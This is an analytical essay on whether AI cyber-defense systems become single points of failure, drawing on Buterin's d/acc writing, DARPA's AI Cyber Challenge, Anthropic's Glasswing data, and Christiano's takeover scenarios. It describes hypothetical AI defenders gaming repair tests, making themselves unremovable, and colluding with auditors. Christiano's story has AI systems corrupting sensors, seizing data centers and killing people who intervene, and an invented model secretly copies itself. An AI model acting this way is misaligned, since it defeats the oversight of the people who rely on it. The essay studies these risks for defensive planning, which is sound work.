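# Defensive AI systems as a single point of failure

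## What is a defense-dominant world, and what would AI do in it?

In a defense-dominant world, defending against a serious attack usually takes fewer resources, or succeeds more often, than carrying it out. The term describes terrain and technology, not anyone's intentions. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gives Switzerland as the obvious example. Mountains make the country hard to invade, and Buterin thinks this is a large part of why such a decentralized state has survived. His opposite example is the open Eurasian steppe, where armies move easily.

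Some attacks succeed even in a defense-dominant world, and the balance between attack and defense can differ between fields. A country might have well-protected computers and almost no protection against a new biological virus.

### Hardening

Hardening means making a target less vulnerable before an attack. The Open Source Security Foundation's glossary (OpenSSF, 2025) uses the word for any process that reduces vulnerabilities, even if it doesn't completely prevent any attack. It also quotes a narrower American standard, under which hardening means "patching vulnerabilities and turning off nonessential services". The broad sense is more useful here because it also covers things other than computers.

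The sandbox is a good example in software. A web browser runs each application in a closed compartment, where it cannot reach arbitrary files on the computer. This limits the damage a malicious application can do, and nobody has to identify the attacker first.

In biology, for example, indoor air filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps reduce the spread of airborne disease whether or not anyone knows that a disease is present. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) gives rough numbers for how much such measures could help. It responds to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others that has one ending in which a superhuman AI kills almost everyone with engineered diseases. Buterin supposes that better air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, rapid tests by a factor of 3 because infected people would learn at once that they should stay home, and a mild boost to the immune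 system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. R0 is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune, and an outbreak dies out if the number stays below 1. Measles has a textbook R0 of about 12 to 18, so dividing by 18 would bring it to somewhere between 0.7 and 1. These factors are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the measures don't overlap. Unlike the filters, the tests also do nothing unless people act on the results.

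Hardening information means making an audience harder to mislead. Buterin's favorite example is Community Notes, the system on Twitter (now X) that attaches corrections to posts. Its algorithm displays notes that users from across the political spectrum approve, so one camp cannot get a note displayed by numbers alone. He considers defending information harder than computer security because reasonable people often disagree about who is spreading falsehoods, while they agree that a thief emptying a wallet is the attacker.

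### Where the hope comes from

Buterin wrote the 2023 essay in response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). He shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but objected that its direction matters as well as its speed. He called his alternative "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, and the "d" also stands for decentralization, democracy and "differential". "Differential" refers to differential technology development, an older idea from effective altruist writing, which means promoting technologies that favor defense and discouraging those that favor attack. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) reads the essay as a thoughtful account of what taking that idea seriously would involve, but notes that Buterin leaves open how markets would have to change to pay for it.

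The argument is also political. Buterin expects a world where attack is easy to end up with either recurring catastrophe or a protector who takes charge and never leaves. Easier defense reduces the need for such a protector. A more secure internet gives governments less reason to invade everyone's privacy to catch hackers, and faster vaccines give them less reason to go after people who spread a disease. In *d/acc*, his January 2025 restatement, Buterin (2025) says that the technology should keep people safe "without assuming that 'the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge'". He matches a defense to each way an AI might take over the world: computer security against hacking, biodefense against a plague, and information defense against mass persuasion.

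He illustrates success with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Pocket air testers receive a software update that lets them detect the new virus. A person with an immune condition relies on an AI assistant running on her own device to recommend restaurants with safe air. Most people do nothing at first and depend on the filters already in their buildings. About 60% compliance with simple rules (wear a mask if the tester beeps, stay home if infected) is enough, and two months later the outbreak is over. AI has a fairly modest part in this story, as an adviser that works for the person who owns it.

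AI plays a much larger part in Buterin's argument about software. In his July 2025 essay, he claims that the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favors defense. A superhuman bug finder would help attackers find plenty of bugs if only they had it, but if everyone has one, developers can run it on each new version of a program and remove the flaws before release. He expects some bugs to survive, either because people struggle to state what they want a program to do or because nobody bothers to secure unimportant components. Buterin admits that he is more optimistic than most experts in the field. He also prefers protecting potential victims to hunting attackers, partly because a powerful AI could subvert top-down defenses.

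Buterin found the objection about time most compelling. If human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years beyond that, there may not be time to install all the filters and rewrite all the software. He proposed adding measures to slow AI development, such as legal liability and a way to pause industrial AI hardware, and called both temporary stopgaps. The idea has still found backers. The podcast 80,000 Hours reported that Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, opened a program for defensive acceleration companies after the essay appeared.

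### Monitors, filters and patchers

An AI defender is an AI system that people trust with protective work. Ali Nouri makes the broadest case for building such systems in *To defend against malicious AI* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2025). He argues that export controls and company safeguards cannot contain a technology that is easy to copy, and that the United States therefore needs AI that detects and stops attacks. The systems he describes do quite different jobs, and how much trust each one needs depends on what information it receives, what it is allowed to do and how fast it acts.

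A monitor detects threats by learning from past records what normal activity looks like and flagging departures from it. Banks already use monitors that flag suspicious payments within milliseconds. Nouri wants similar monitors for the electricity grid, where a model trained on ordinary readings could detect strange voltages or hidden code at a substation before equipment is damaged. A monitor has to watch all the activity to find what is abnormal. Some monitors only alert a human, while others can freeze an account or disconnect a machine from the network before any human knows that something is wrong.

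A filter judges one item at a time, such as a question to a chatbot, the chatbot's answer or an order for synthetic DNA. It can pass the item, block it or hold it for review. In Nouri's proposal for DNA laboratories, a model compares every requested sequence with a regularly updated database of pathogen fragments and halts production if it finds a toxin gene. The time available depends on how long the customer will wait, perhaps a second for a chatbot and much longer for DNA. A filter does not need to change anything on the customer's machines, but wrongly blocking a hospital's order could do real harm.

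A patcher finds flaws in software and repairs them. It has to read the code, and in its strongest form it also installs the repair. Nouri cites the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, as a demonstration that AI systems can find and fix flaws automatically. A patcher will usually be slower than a monitor because it has to write and test each repair. Its actions last longer, though, because the changed code stays on the machine until somebody changes it again.

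Privileged access is the power to read, change or shut down the systems that a defender protects. Patchers that install their own repairs have full privileged access, and monitors that can disconnect machines have much of it. Nouri wants defenders hardened against tampering because they would operate deep inside critical infrastructure. He wants them to face the same simulated attacks and supply-chain checks as other national-security systems. His article is a policy proposal and gives no error rates, so it is better evidence of what people hope to build than of how well any of it works.

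### A patching service for a whole country

AI programs that patch software already exist. Suppose a country's hospitals, banks and power companies all use one AI patching service to maintain their software. The service scans each customer's code and settings around the clock. When it finds a flaw, it writes a repair, tests it on a copy of the customer's system, and sends it out as an update. Each update carries a digital signature, a cryptographic stamp that the customer's machine checks before installing the update. Customers let updates install automatically because a committee would take weeks to approve each repair, and an attacker with a similar AI might find the same flaw within hours.

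To do this work, the service needs access to nearly all the software the country runs on and permission to change it without asking each time. It must also guard the signing key, since the machines will accept any update with the right signature. As it works, it builds up a list of flaws it has found but not yet repaired, which would be very useful to an attacker.

### How a defender can fail

Such a service could fail because of misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims or follows tendencies that its developers and users did not intend. This can happen without deliberate scheming by the AI. If training rewarded the service for repairs that pass tests, it may have learned to pass tests without fixing the underlying flaws. The service could also be subverted, which means that an outside party, an insider or another AI system makes it work for the wrong side. Finally, it could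 have an ordinary bug, a mistake in code or data that serves nobody's purpose and affects every customer because they all depend on the same service.

When the service fails, protection may stop, or it may appear to continue while missing a whole class of threats. The service's access to its customers' machines may also become the means of harm. Any of the causes can lead to any of these effects, as some hypothetical cases show.

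| Cause | Protection stops | A class of threats gets through | The service's access does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | The service stops attempting difficult repairs, which lower its score | Its repairs pass the tests and leave the flaw open | It alters customers' settings so that they cannot remove it |
| Subversion | An intruder disables the service just before an attack | A bribed employee exempts one kind of flaw from the scans | A thief with the signing key sends out malicious code as an update |
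| Ordinary bug | An expired certificate blocks all updates | The scanner skips files in one programming language | A faulty update crashes every machine that installs it |

An outage is the easiest failure to notice. The hospitals' computers keep running on yesterday's software, and staff can go back to patching by hand if the hospitals still employ people who know how. With a silent gap, the reports keep showing successful repairs, and the first sign of trouble may be a break-in. Harm through the service's own access needs no outside attacker and can spread as fast as updates do. The crash in the bottom right corner belongs in this column even though nobody intended it.

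These causes can overlap in practice. An intruder may get in through an ordinary bug, and a misaligned service might leave a way in for an intruder. They are worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. Engineers can fix a bug in the code, or lock out an intruder and replace the stolen key, but neither repair would change a misaligned system's goals.

### One defender, or several with the same flaw

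A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone brings down everything that depends on it. The patching service is one, at least for protection against new software flaws. The country could instead hire three services, one each for the hospitals, the banks and the power companies, so that an outage at one would leave the other two working. But if the three services used separate AI models trained on much the same data, they might all overlook the same kind of flaw, and an attacker who discovered it could break into systems in all three sectors.

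A correlated failure occurs when several systems fail on the same cases, or at the same time, more often than they would by chance. Systems fail independently when one system's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Independence is a relationship between two systems, so nobody can establish it by inspecting only one of them.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on it. Let two services check the same code, and let each miss a share *p* of the flaws. The share that both miss is

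*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

where *r* is the correlation between their misses, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same flaws. With *p* at 10%, two independent services together miss 1%. At a correlation of 0.5 they miss 5.5%. At 1 they miss 10%, and the second service has added nothing.

Ethereum is a real example of people managing this problem. Many owners run the network's computers, so no one machine can bring it down. But those computers run only a handful of programs, and a bug in a popular one could affect every computer running it at once. The community therefore tries to keep any single program from running more than half of the network. The share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70% to under 45% by late 2023, which Buterin credits to deliberate, coordinated effort rather than the market. Adding more machines that ran Prysm would not have helped,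 because they would have had the same bugs. Similarly, a spare copy of the patching service would keep repairs coming through an outage but would miss the same flaws as the original.

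## Does strong defense have to rest on a few AI systems?

The imagined patching service becomes a country's single point of failure only if defenders cannot manage without AI and the AI comes from very few sources. Either condition could hold without the other. A country might depend completely on AI patchers but have fifty unrelated ones to choose from, or its companies might all buy from one AI laboratory but only for work that their own staff could take over at short notice.

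### The argument from speed and volume

There is far more software than people can check by hand. When the AI company Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave examples of flaws that people had missed for decades. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another flaw went unnoticed for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had hit five million times. If attackers get an AI that finds such flaws, defenders need a tool that can check as much code equally well.

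Speed matters because months can pass after somebody finds a flaw before developers write a repair and users install it. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after they discover it, or about 45 days after a repair comes out if that is sooner, so that users have time to update. A May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argued that models like Mythos greatly reduce the time and money an attacker needs to find and exploit a flaw. This makes each day of delay more dangerous.

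Anthropic sells these models, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The argument gives defenders a good reason to use AI to look for flaws, but it doesn't show that an AI must install the repairs or run the network. The same update recommends older measures, such as safer default settings, multi-factor authentication and thorough logs, because they help even when a repair arrives late.

### A competition with no humans allowed

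DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested whether AI could do a patcher's whole job. Seven of the 42 teams that entered reached the final in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the final in *SoK* from the teams' code and the organizers' records. The organizers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, then barred the teams from touching their systems for about 143 hours. A system could score by submitting an input that triggered a flaw, for example by crashing the program. It scored more for a repair that removed the flaw and left the program working.

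Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43, which is 68% of those planted and 80% of those found. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) incorrectly gives 68% as the share of found flaws that were repaired, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) repeats the figure. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote repairs for 11 of them. Teams submitted repairs in an average of 45 minutes.

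The challenge is often quoted as costing about $152 a task, but DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a task was any successful submission, including an input that triggers a flaw or a correct verdict on a bug report. The teams spent about $359,000 in all, or roughly $6,600 for each of the 54 flaws they repaired (43 planted and 11 genuine). A single service might pay less per repair, since seven teams were working on the same programs.

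This is strong evidence that AI systems can find and repair flaws unaided, but weaker evidence about how they would do in a hospital. The organizers supplied ready-made test programs for running the code, and they modeled most of the planted flaws on old ones. The scoring also penalized mistakes lightly. A team that got half its submissions wrong lost only about 6% of its score on that challenge, while a hospital could not tolerate a patcher that was wrong half the time. And the totals combine seven systems, so a customer with only one would probably have fewer flaws repaired.

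The teams also differed in how much they relied on AI. The team 42-b3yond-6ug searched for bugs mainly with conventional program analysis and fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. It used language models only for supporting tasks, such as suggesting inputs to start from. Trail of Bits, which finished second, used language models only where traditional tools fell short, and avoided the most expensive ones. Across all seven teams, language models accounted for $82,000 of the $359,000. So a good patcher needs a lot of automation, but it may not need the most powerful model.

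### Many flaws found, few repaired

Project Glasswing is a test on real-world software. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and withheld it from the public because the model lacked adequate safeguards against misuse. According to CNA, the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more between April and October. The partners' total comes from a survey of only some of them, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. Outsiders have little way to check this, because publishing details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers.

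Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, is much less impressed. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he reports that only 217 of the 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public data from November were marked fixed.

The 129,000 and the 37,966 are counts of different things. Glasswing's partners verified the 129,000 flaws while searching software they build or maintain. The 37,966 are "candidates" from Anthropic's scans of open-source projects, and most are unchecked. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines candidates as all the distinct crashes and suspected flaws that Claude produced, before any review. Dividing 217 by 129,000 would therefore be meaningless. Dividing it by 37,966 gives 0.57%, but that is a share of candidates, many of which nobody has yet reported to a developer.

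On November 2, Anthropic (2026) published counts that show where the findings accumulate. Maintainers are the people, often volunteers, who look after an open-source program.

| Stage | Findings | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 | 15.8% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% |
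| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 9.6% |
| Repaired | 629 | 1.7% |

Not every stage is a subset of the one before it, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without an outside review. Repairs are probably best compared with reports, since maintainers can hardly repair flaws they haven't heard about, and 12.4% of reported flaws had a known repair.

Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 repairs, almost three times Garrity's count of 217. He took his number from the ledger, a public list that lets outsiders check later what Anthropic had found and when. Only 3.0% of its 7,349 entries were marked fixed. In September, Garrity (2026) had already noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard showed 421 repairs and the ledger 202, and he suspected that nobody had reviewed the ledger properly. By November the dashboard count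 had risen by 208 and the ledger count by 15. His claim that repairs have almost stopped therefore relies on a ledger that is probably incomplete. He also traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number marked fixed in the ledger.

Press coverage has also introduced some errors. Poireault (2026) says in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that 4,866 reported findings are almost 13% of 5,276 valid ones, but the correct share is 92%.

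Garrity's doubts about quality are better supported. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but this rate includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. By November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had rejected 19 of Anthropic's 34 reports about it as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. He had not yet decided on the other nine. Maintainers also gave lower severity ratings than Claude did. Among findings that both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

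### People are still the bottleneck

Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". Six outside firms reproduce each suspected flaw, judge its severity and write a report. A maintainer then has to understand the report, design a repair and release it. In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos took an average of two weeks to repair, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Companies repairing their own code moved faster. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code and suggests repairs, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in about three weeks.

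At present, AI mostly finds flaws and people decide what to do about them, which limits what a bad AI defender could do. In Claude Security, a person must approve every repair before it is applied, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). A faulty or subverted model could still overlook flaws or suggest harmful repairs, but unlike the imagined patching service, it could not apply repairs without a reviewer's approval.

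But the delay is also dangerous. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, and only 1,862 reviewed findings had reached maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates or already known. Others were real flaws that Anthropic had not reported because it lacked the capacity. Attackers with a similar model could find these flaws independently, and anyone who stole the list could learn of them without a model.

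There is strong pressure to remove people from the process. In October, Anthropic said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

Anthropic then released a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves, Poireault reports. The results still need checking, but the maintainers do it instead of Anthropic's contractors. The AI Cyber Challenge suggests a more drastic solution, where software writes, tests and submits a repair within an hour. The evidence so far supports using AI to find flaws at this scale. It doesn't yet show that defenders must let AI repair them unsupervised, although the backlog is a reason to try.

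### How concentrated is the supply?

Many AI services run on cloud infrastructure, and three companies controlled about 70% of it worldwide in 2024, according to figures from the reinsurer Swiss Re in cash.ch's *Swiss Re warnt vor wachsenden systemischen Risiken durch KI*. This concentration matters for AI defenders mainly because a cloud outage could stop several at once, though the figure doesn't measure who supplies them. Customers on different clouds may also be running the same model, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Glasswing's participants access to Mythos Preview.

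Financial regulators worry about a similar dependence. In a letter of August 28, 2026, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, warned the G20's finance ministers that advanced AI could undermine confidence across markets, "especially due to highly concentrated third-party service providers". In the letter, which Infosecurity Magazine quotes, he also urged firms to prepare for disruption that hits many of them through a shared supplier. Bailey is concerned that AI makes existing concentration more dangerous, whether or not the suppliers use AI for defense.

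Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026) describes a November 2026 report by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that distinguishes dependence on a shared supplier from correlated failure among different suppliers' systems. The report also warns that buying from several vendors can give a false sense of security, according to Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken*. The researchers interviewed 50 people, 36 of them Zurich executives, and did not test any AI systems, so the report is informed opinion about what might happen. Zurich also has a financial interest in the subject because it would have to pay some of the claims.

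In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained that the project's mailing list for security reports had become "almost entirely unmanageable". Many researchers were using the same AI tools, so they kept reporting the same bugs. Having many researchers adds less diversity to a defense if they all use the same model to decide where to look. Infosecurity Magazine, which reports his complaint, also found that messages to the security team of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had risen from about nine a month to roughly 70. The duplicates don't prove that the tools overlook the same bugs, since they may all find the easy ones first.

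Anthropic uses "duplicate" in its ledger for a bug that matches another of its own findings. The number of duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November, and most of that increase may simply reflect Anthropic cleaning up its list. Garrity took the increase as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, but it is weaker evidence of that than it looks.

### Who gets the strongest models

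A model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, so the companies with the strongest models restrict access to them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that more than 200 companies and governments had received access. OpenAI was vetting security researchers in a similar way. Its Daybreak program gives defenders a specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to The Hacker News (2026).

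In October Anthropic reorganized its program into three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes.

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malware, checking suspected flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorized simulated attacks, including writing working exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 |
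| Specialized | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organizations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 |

These tiers determine what people may ask the model to do. Customers still decide whether to give it privileged access to their computers. But the tiers give Anthropic a lot of power over its customers' defenses, since it can narrow or withdraw their access to the model at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

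Many more organizations may come to depend on Mythos without applying for anything. In August, Anthropic said it was working with security companies to build Mythos 5, the successor model, into their existing products. Customers would receive only results, such as a security alert or a suggested repair, which makes the model harder to misuse. But a hospital and its bank could buy from competing vendors and still depend on the same model.

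An AI defender can become unavailable everywhere without a bug or an attack. TechRadar's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk*, an opinion piece by a director at the software support company Origina, describes how one outside decision, connected with export controls, suddenly cut many organizations off from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Access later returned, and the piece gives no figures for the harm.

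### Shared repair services

Governments and companies are also building central services for repairing software. In July 2026 the US government launched Gold Eagle, which the White House called "a coordinated system to receive and patch cyber vulnerabilities". Infosecurity Magazine reports that it will become a clearinghouse for flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure, and should involve the cybersecurity agency CISA, the Treasury, the Defense Department and private companies. The White House's description would allow AI to sort reports and draft repairs but doesn't give it authority to install them. A clearinghouse would still concentrate risk, because it would hold reports of many unrepaired flaws in one place.

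Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is promoting an AI-powered "Cyber Shield" on a national scale. How much trust it would require depends on whether its AI is allowed only to warn network operators or also to block traffic and change software.

Some private services already resemble the imagined patching service more closely. Members of Athena, a coalition led by the software company Chainguard, pool flaws they have found with models from Glasswing and Daybreak. Chainguard privately repairs the affected programs, using an automated system that builds, tests and publishes software, and gives members the repaired versions before the flaws become public. It said in early July that Athena had processed more than 40,000 flaws. Lightwell, a rival service from IBM and Red Hat, also sends customers digitally signed software, but has 20,000 engineers assigned to it. In both cases, many customers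 trust one company's repairs, whichever AI model helped write them.

### Forces in the other direction

Competition could still spread the supply of defensive AI across more companies. OpenAI already offers an alternative to Mythos, and Anthropic expects many companies to develop equally capable models soon. Anthropic also says that generally available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Defenders who need only a fairly good model will have more suppliers to choose from than those who need the best one.

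DARPA arranged for all seven finalists' systems to become open source, so anyone can inspect, copy and adapt them. Zhang and colleagues report that five of the seven included software for switching between model suppliers. A defender built this way could keep working if one supplier withdrew its model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would add further protection because no company can switch off a copy already on a customer's machine. Someone would still have to pay for the computers and check that the replacement was good enough.

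Using models from different vendors does not guarantee that they will fail independently, because they typically train on overlapping public data, as Ghanem points out. Having rival suppliers is a good safeguard against an outage or a withdrawn license, but a less certain one against a flaw that their models share.

Defenders today depend on a few AI systems, but in a fairly narrow way. A few companies supply the strongest flaw-finding models and decide who may use them. If they all withdrew those models, defenders would find new flaws more slowly, and attackers with their own models would gain an advantage. But the repairs already installed would keep working, and maintainers could still write new ones. Defenders would depend on these models much more if customers let the same few models write and install repairs without human approval, especially if customers also dismissed the people who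 knew how to do that work by hand.

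## Why can hardening not protect against the defenders themselves?

Hardening mostly works by keeping outsiders out, but the imagined patching service already has access to its customers' systems. It maintains their sandboxes, so it can also rewrite them, and it holds the signing key for their updates. The service would also install any further hardening its customers ordered, so that hardening would have the same weakness.

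Companies have long had a version of this problem with their system administrators. They manage it by having a second administrator review important changes, keeping logs that the first one can't edit, and dismissing people as a last resort. These remedies require somebody else who understands the work and can take it over. If only other AI systems can do that, the company has to trust them instead.

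Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an early version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He used the term "immune systems" for attempts to suppress AI systems that try to increase their own influence. An immune system works only while it knows more than the systems it is looking for. Once they can outthink it, they can avoid detection and perhaps take it over. If AI is more sophisticated than people, people will have to automate the immune system, and the training that produces it may make it seek influence too.

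### The argument in five steps

The argument also covers defenders that don't seek influence, because a stolen key or an ordinary bug could do similar damage.

1. People depend on AI defenders to keep them safe from other threats.
2. The defenders have privileged access and act faster than people can check.
3. The defenders install, maintain or certify the hardening.
4. A defender that fails can therefore remove the hardening or corrupt it before anyone stops it.
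5. The defenders share a cause of failure, so this can happen everywhere at once.

Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3. The rest are claims about the world, and any of them could be false.

How much people depend on a defender is partly a question of time. If the patching service fails, the country is in danger only if attackers find new ways in before somebody restores or replaces it. If a replacement takes two weeks and attackers need a month, the failure is an expensive nuisance. But if attackers need only two days, and the hospitals have dismissed the staff who could patch by hand, the country is exposed for the remaining twelve days until the replacement is ready.

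Christiano thinks dependence could eventually become permanent. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he described a collective system that has become much more powerful than humans. People would have no alternative to it, and it could stop them from undoing the changes, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would by then be an AI that didn't want to go back. The present is far from that, since maintainers can still write repairs without AI.

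Customers choose whether to give a defensive system privileged access. The patching service has it because customers let updates install automatically, while users of Claude Security still approve each repair. Attackers' speed puts pressure on customers to skip review, but the number of repairs might not make review impractical. If the service wrote 2,000 repairs a day and a careful review took two hours, the country would need about 500 full-time reviewers, far fewer than the 20,000 engineers that IBM and Red Hat have assigned to their own repair service. Review would delay each repair by at least two hours, and whether that mattered would depend on how fast attackers were.

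Human review has a more serious problem if the reviewers cannot follow the work. Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* gives some reasons to expect this. AI systems think quickly, exist in large numbers and have seen far more data about their field than any person has. At present, people who deploy an AI system often have to understand it quite well, but he expects AI to take over that work too. A member of the audience objected to this. Five hundred reviewers who approve code they don't understand would add a delay but very little safety.

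The patching service could undermine hardening when it installs, maintains or certifies protections. It could leave a gap in a new protection from the start, or weaken an old one that people built themselves and that had worked for years. A service that only certifies other companies' repairs doesn't need access to customers' computers, but it can still do harm by approving a bad repair, because customers act on its verdict. Denying an AI direct control of computers is therefore not enough if people still rely on its reports.

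AI companies have also begun to use their models for research on the safety of later models, so a faulty defender could affect the next generation of defenders. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns that misaligned systems doing this research could make future models less safe in ways that are hard to detect. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly review of research papers, a model that quietly undermined monitors and evaluations could corrupt the evidence behind every later claim that a system is safe. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, however, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four leading models, although two of them often refused openly to help with it, which is at least easy to notice.

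Defensive services that rely on the same model can all fail at once. Suppose a country has three patching services, each with a 5% chance of failing badly in any year. If their failures are independent, all three will fail in the same year about once in 8,000 years. But if one of those five percentage points comes from a flaw in a model that all three use, they will fail together about once a century, or 80 times as often, even though each service is as reliable as before.

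Defenders can also fail together without sharing a supplier. *What failure looks like* describes a cascade that begins with a shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems malfunction, creating conditions that other systems were not trained for, so those malfunction too. Christiano thinks unaided people would struggle to withstand this unless they had already made a large and probably expensive effort to depend less on such systems.

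A disaster might not require all the defenders to fail. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Barten and Martin (2025) propose the "single domain theorem". If attackers can win in one field, and winning there is enough to take over the world, then good defenses in every other field won't help. This is close to true by definition, and they admit it is unclear how capable an AI would have to be in any one field. But it does mean that one corrupted filter for DNA orders might lead to disaster, if a biological attack could be enough to take over the world.

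### A world with no reports of trouble

In 2021, Christiano wrote a story about a society that takes many precautions and still loses control. In the story, AI systems run factories, design new ones and decide which companies to invest in. People can no longer tell a good factory design from a bad one, so they judge the systems by results, such as whether shareholders get paid and whether American cities stay safe in simulated wars.

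Some early failures show the weakness of hardening. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to produce an excellent quarterly report with no revenue behind it. In a war game, the defending drones corrupt the communications from a city so that everything appears fine, then let the enemy take it.

People fix these problems in sensible ways. When they discover a fraud later, they penalize the AI responsible, and when somebody corrects an audit, they train on the corrected figures. They check on the city by both satellite and radio. They audit the auditors and put cameras in the auditors' offices to catch anyone who threatens the auditors. If somebody tampers with one camera, a hundred others can record the tampering.

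Eventually drones can do harm that nobody can trace to an owner, and every city needs automated defenses against theft, kidnapping and extortion. New regulations then make attacks traceable. People are safe, so they can see that the regulations work, but they don't understand how the rules or the surveillance behind them operate. They could still shut the whole system down, though any country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant.

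All these measures teach the AI systems to avoid anything that a sensor or a later investigation would report as trouble. As long as people can eventually discover the truth, the best way to avoid a bad report is to avoid the trouble. But over time, machines build and install most of the sensors and the communications between them. The systems can then also avoid bad reports by taking control of every channel that could carry one.

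There are AI watchdogs too, but they don't help for long. Ordinary auditors find no problem, while auditors trained to be skeptical always find one but can never demonstrate it in a way people understand. Eventually, machines plant security flaws in some sensors and destroy others too quickly for anyone to notice. They seize the data centers, permanently replace the training data with good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

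The story mainly illustrates the third step of the argument. Its world has plenty of hardening, but AI systems build it, maintain it and report on whether it works. These systems also share a cause of failure because they all learned to satisfy the same kind of report. Christiano leaves open whether they coordinate explicitly.

He didn't intend the story as his best forecast. He guessed that it was around the 10th to 20th percentile in several respects, with a harder alignment problem and a more competent society than he expected. It also assumes that every system learns to pursue exactly what its training rewarded, which is outcomes that look good to people. He considered this one of the story's least realistic parts, and systems with other goals would probably cause a failure earlier. The story takes about three years to go from a slightly strange world to the end, which felt a bit fast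 to him. A slower change would give people more time to find solutions.

The most doubtful assumption is probably that nobody can expose the plan. A reader asked why a security AI wouldn't earn a large reward by reporting the others. Christiano replied that if an AI could explain the danger clearly, people would train AIs to do so. So the plan must consist of steps that don't look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out everything suspicious about them. He said this was one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his usual view.

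Software may be a more favorable case for defenders than Christiano's factories. If a rival AI claims that the patching service has hidden a backdoor in hospital computers, the rival can demonstrate the break-in on a test machine, and people can see that it works without understanding the code. Such demonstrations don't help with flaws that no rival finds or dangers that nobody can safely test.

Barten and Martin tell a story with a happier ending. A logistics AI called LogiCore-7 passes its alignment tests, then secretly copies itself and exploits small flaws in warehouse control systems. Security monitors run by a separate body detect strange encrypted traffic, other monitors detect that LogiCore-7 is using too much computing power, and AI advisers help people plan how to isolate it. The defense works because none of the monitors or advisers shares LogiCore-7's fault. If they had all used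 the same underlying model, the story could have ended like Christiano's. The example is invented, and Barten acknowledges that they wrote parts of the essay with AI.

### Buterin's warning and Demski's objection

In a July 2025 essay, Buterin responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a misaligned AI wins the trust of the US government and the American company that built it. In the scenario, an AI called Consensus-1 eventually controls the world and kills almost everyone. Buterin grants much of this for the sake of argument but doubts that the killing would be so easy. He thinks the scenario makes the leading AI enormously powerful while leaving everyone else's defenses roughly unchanged.

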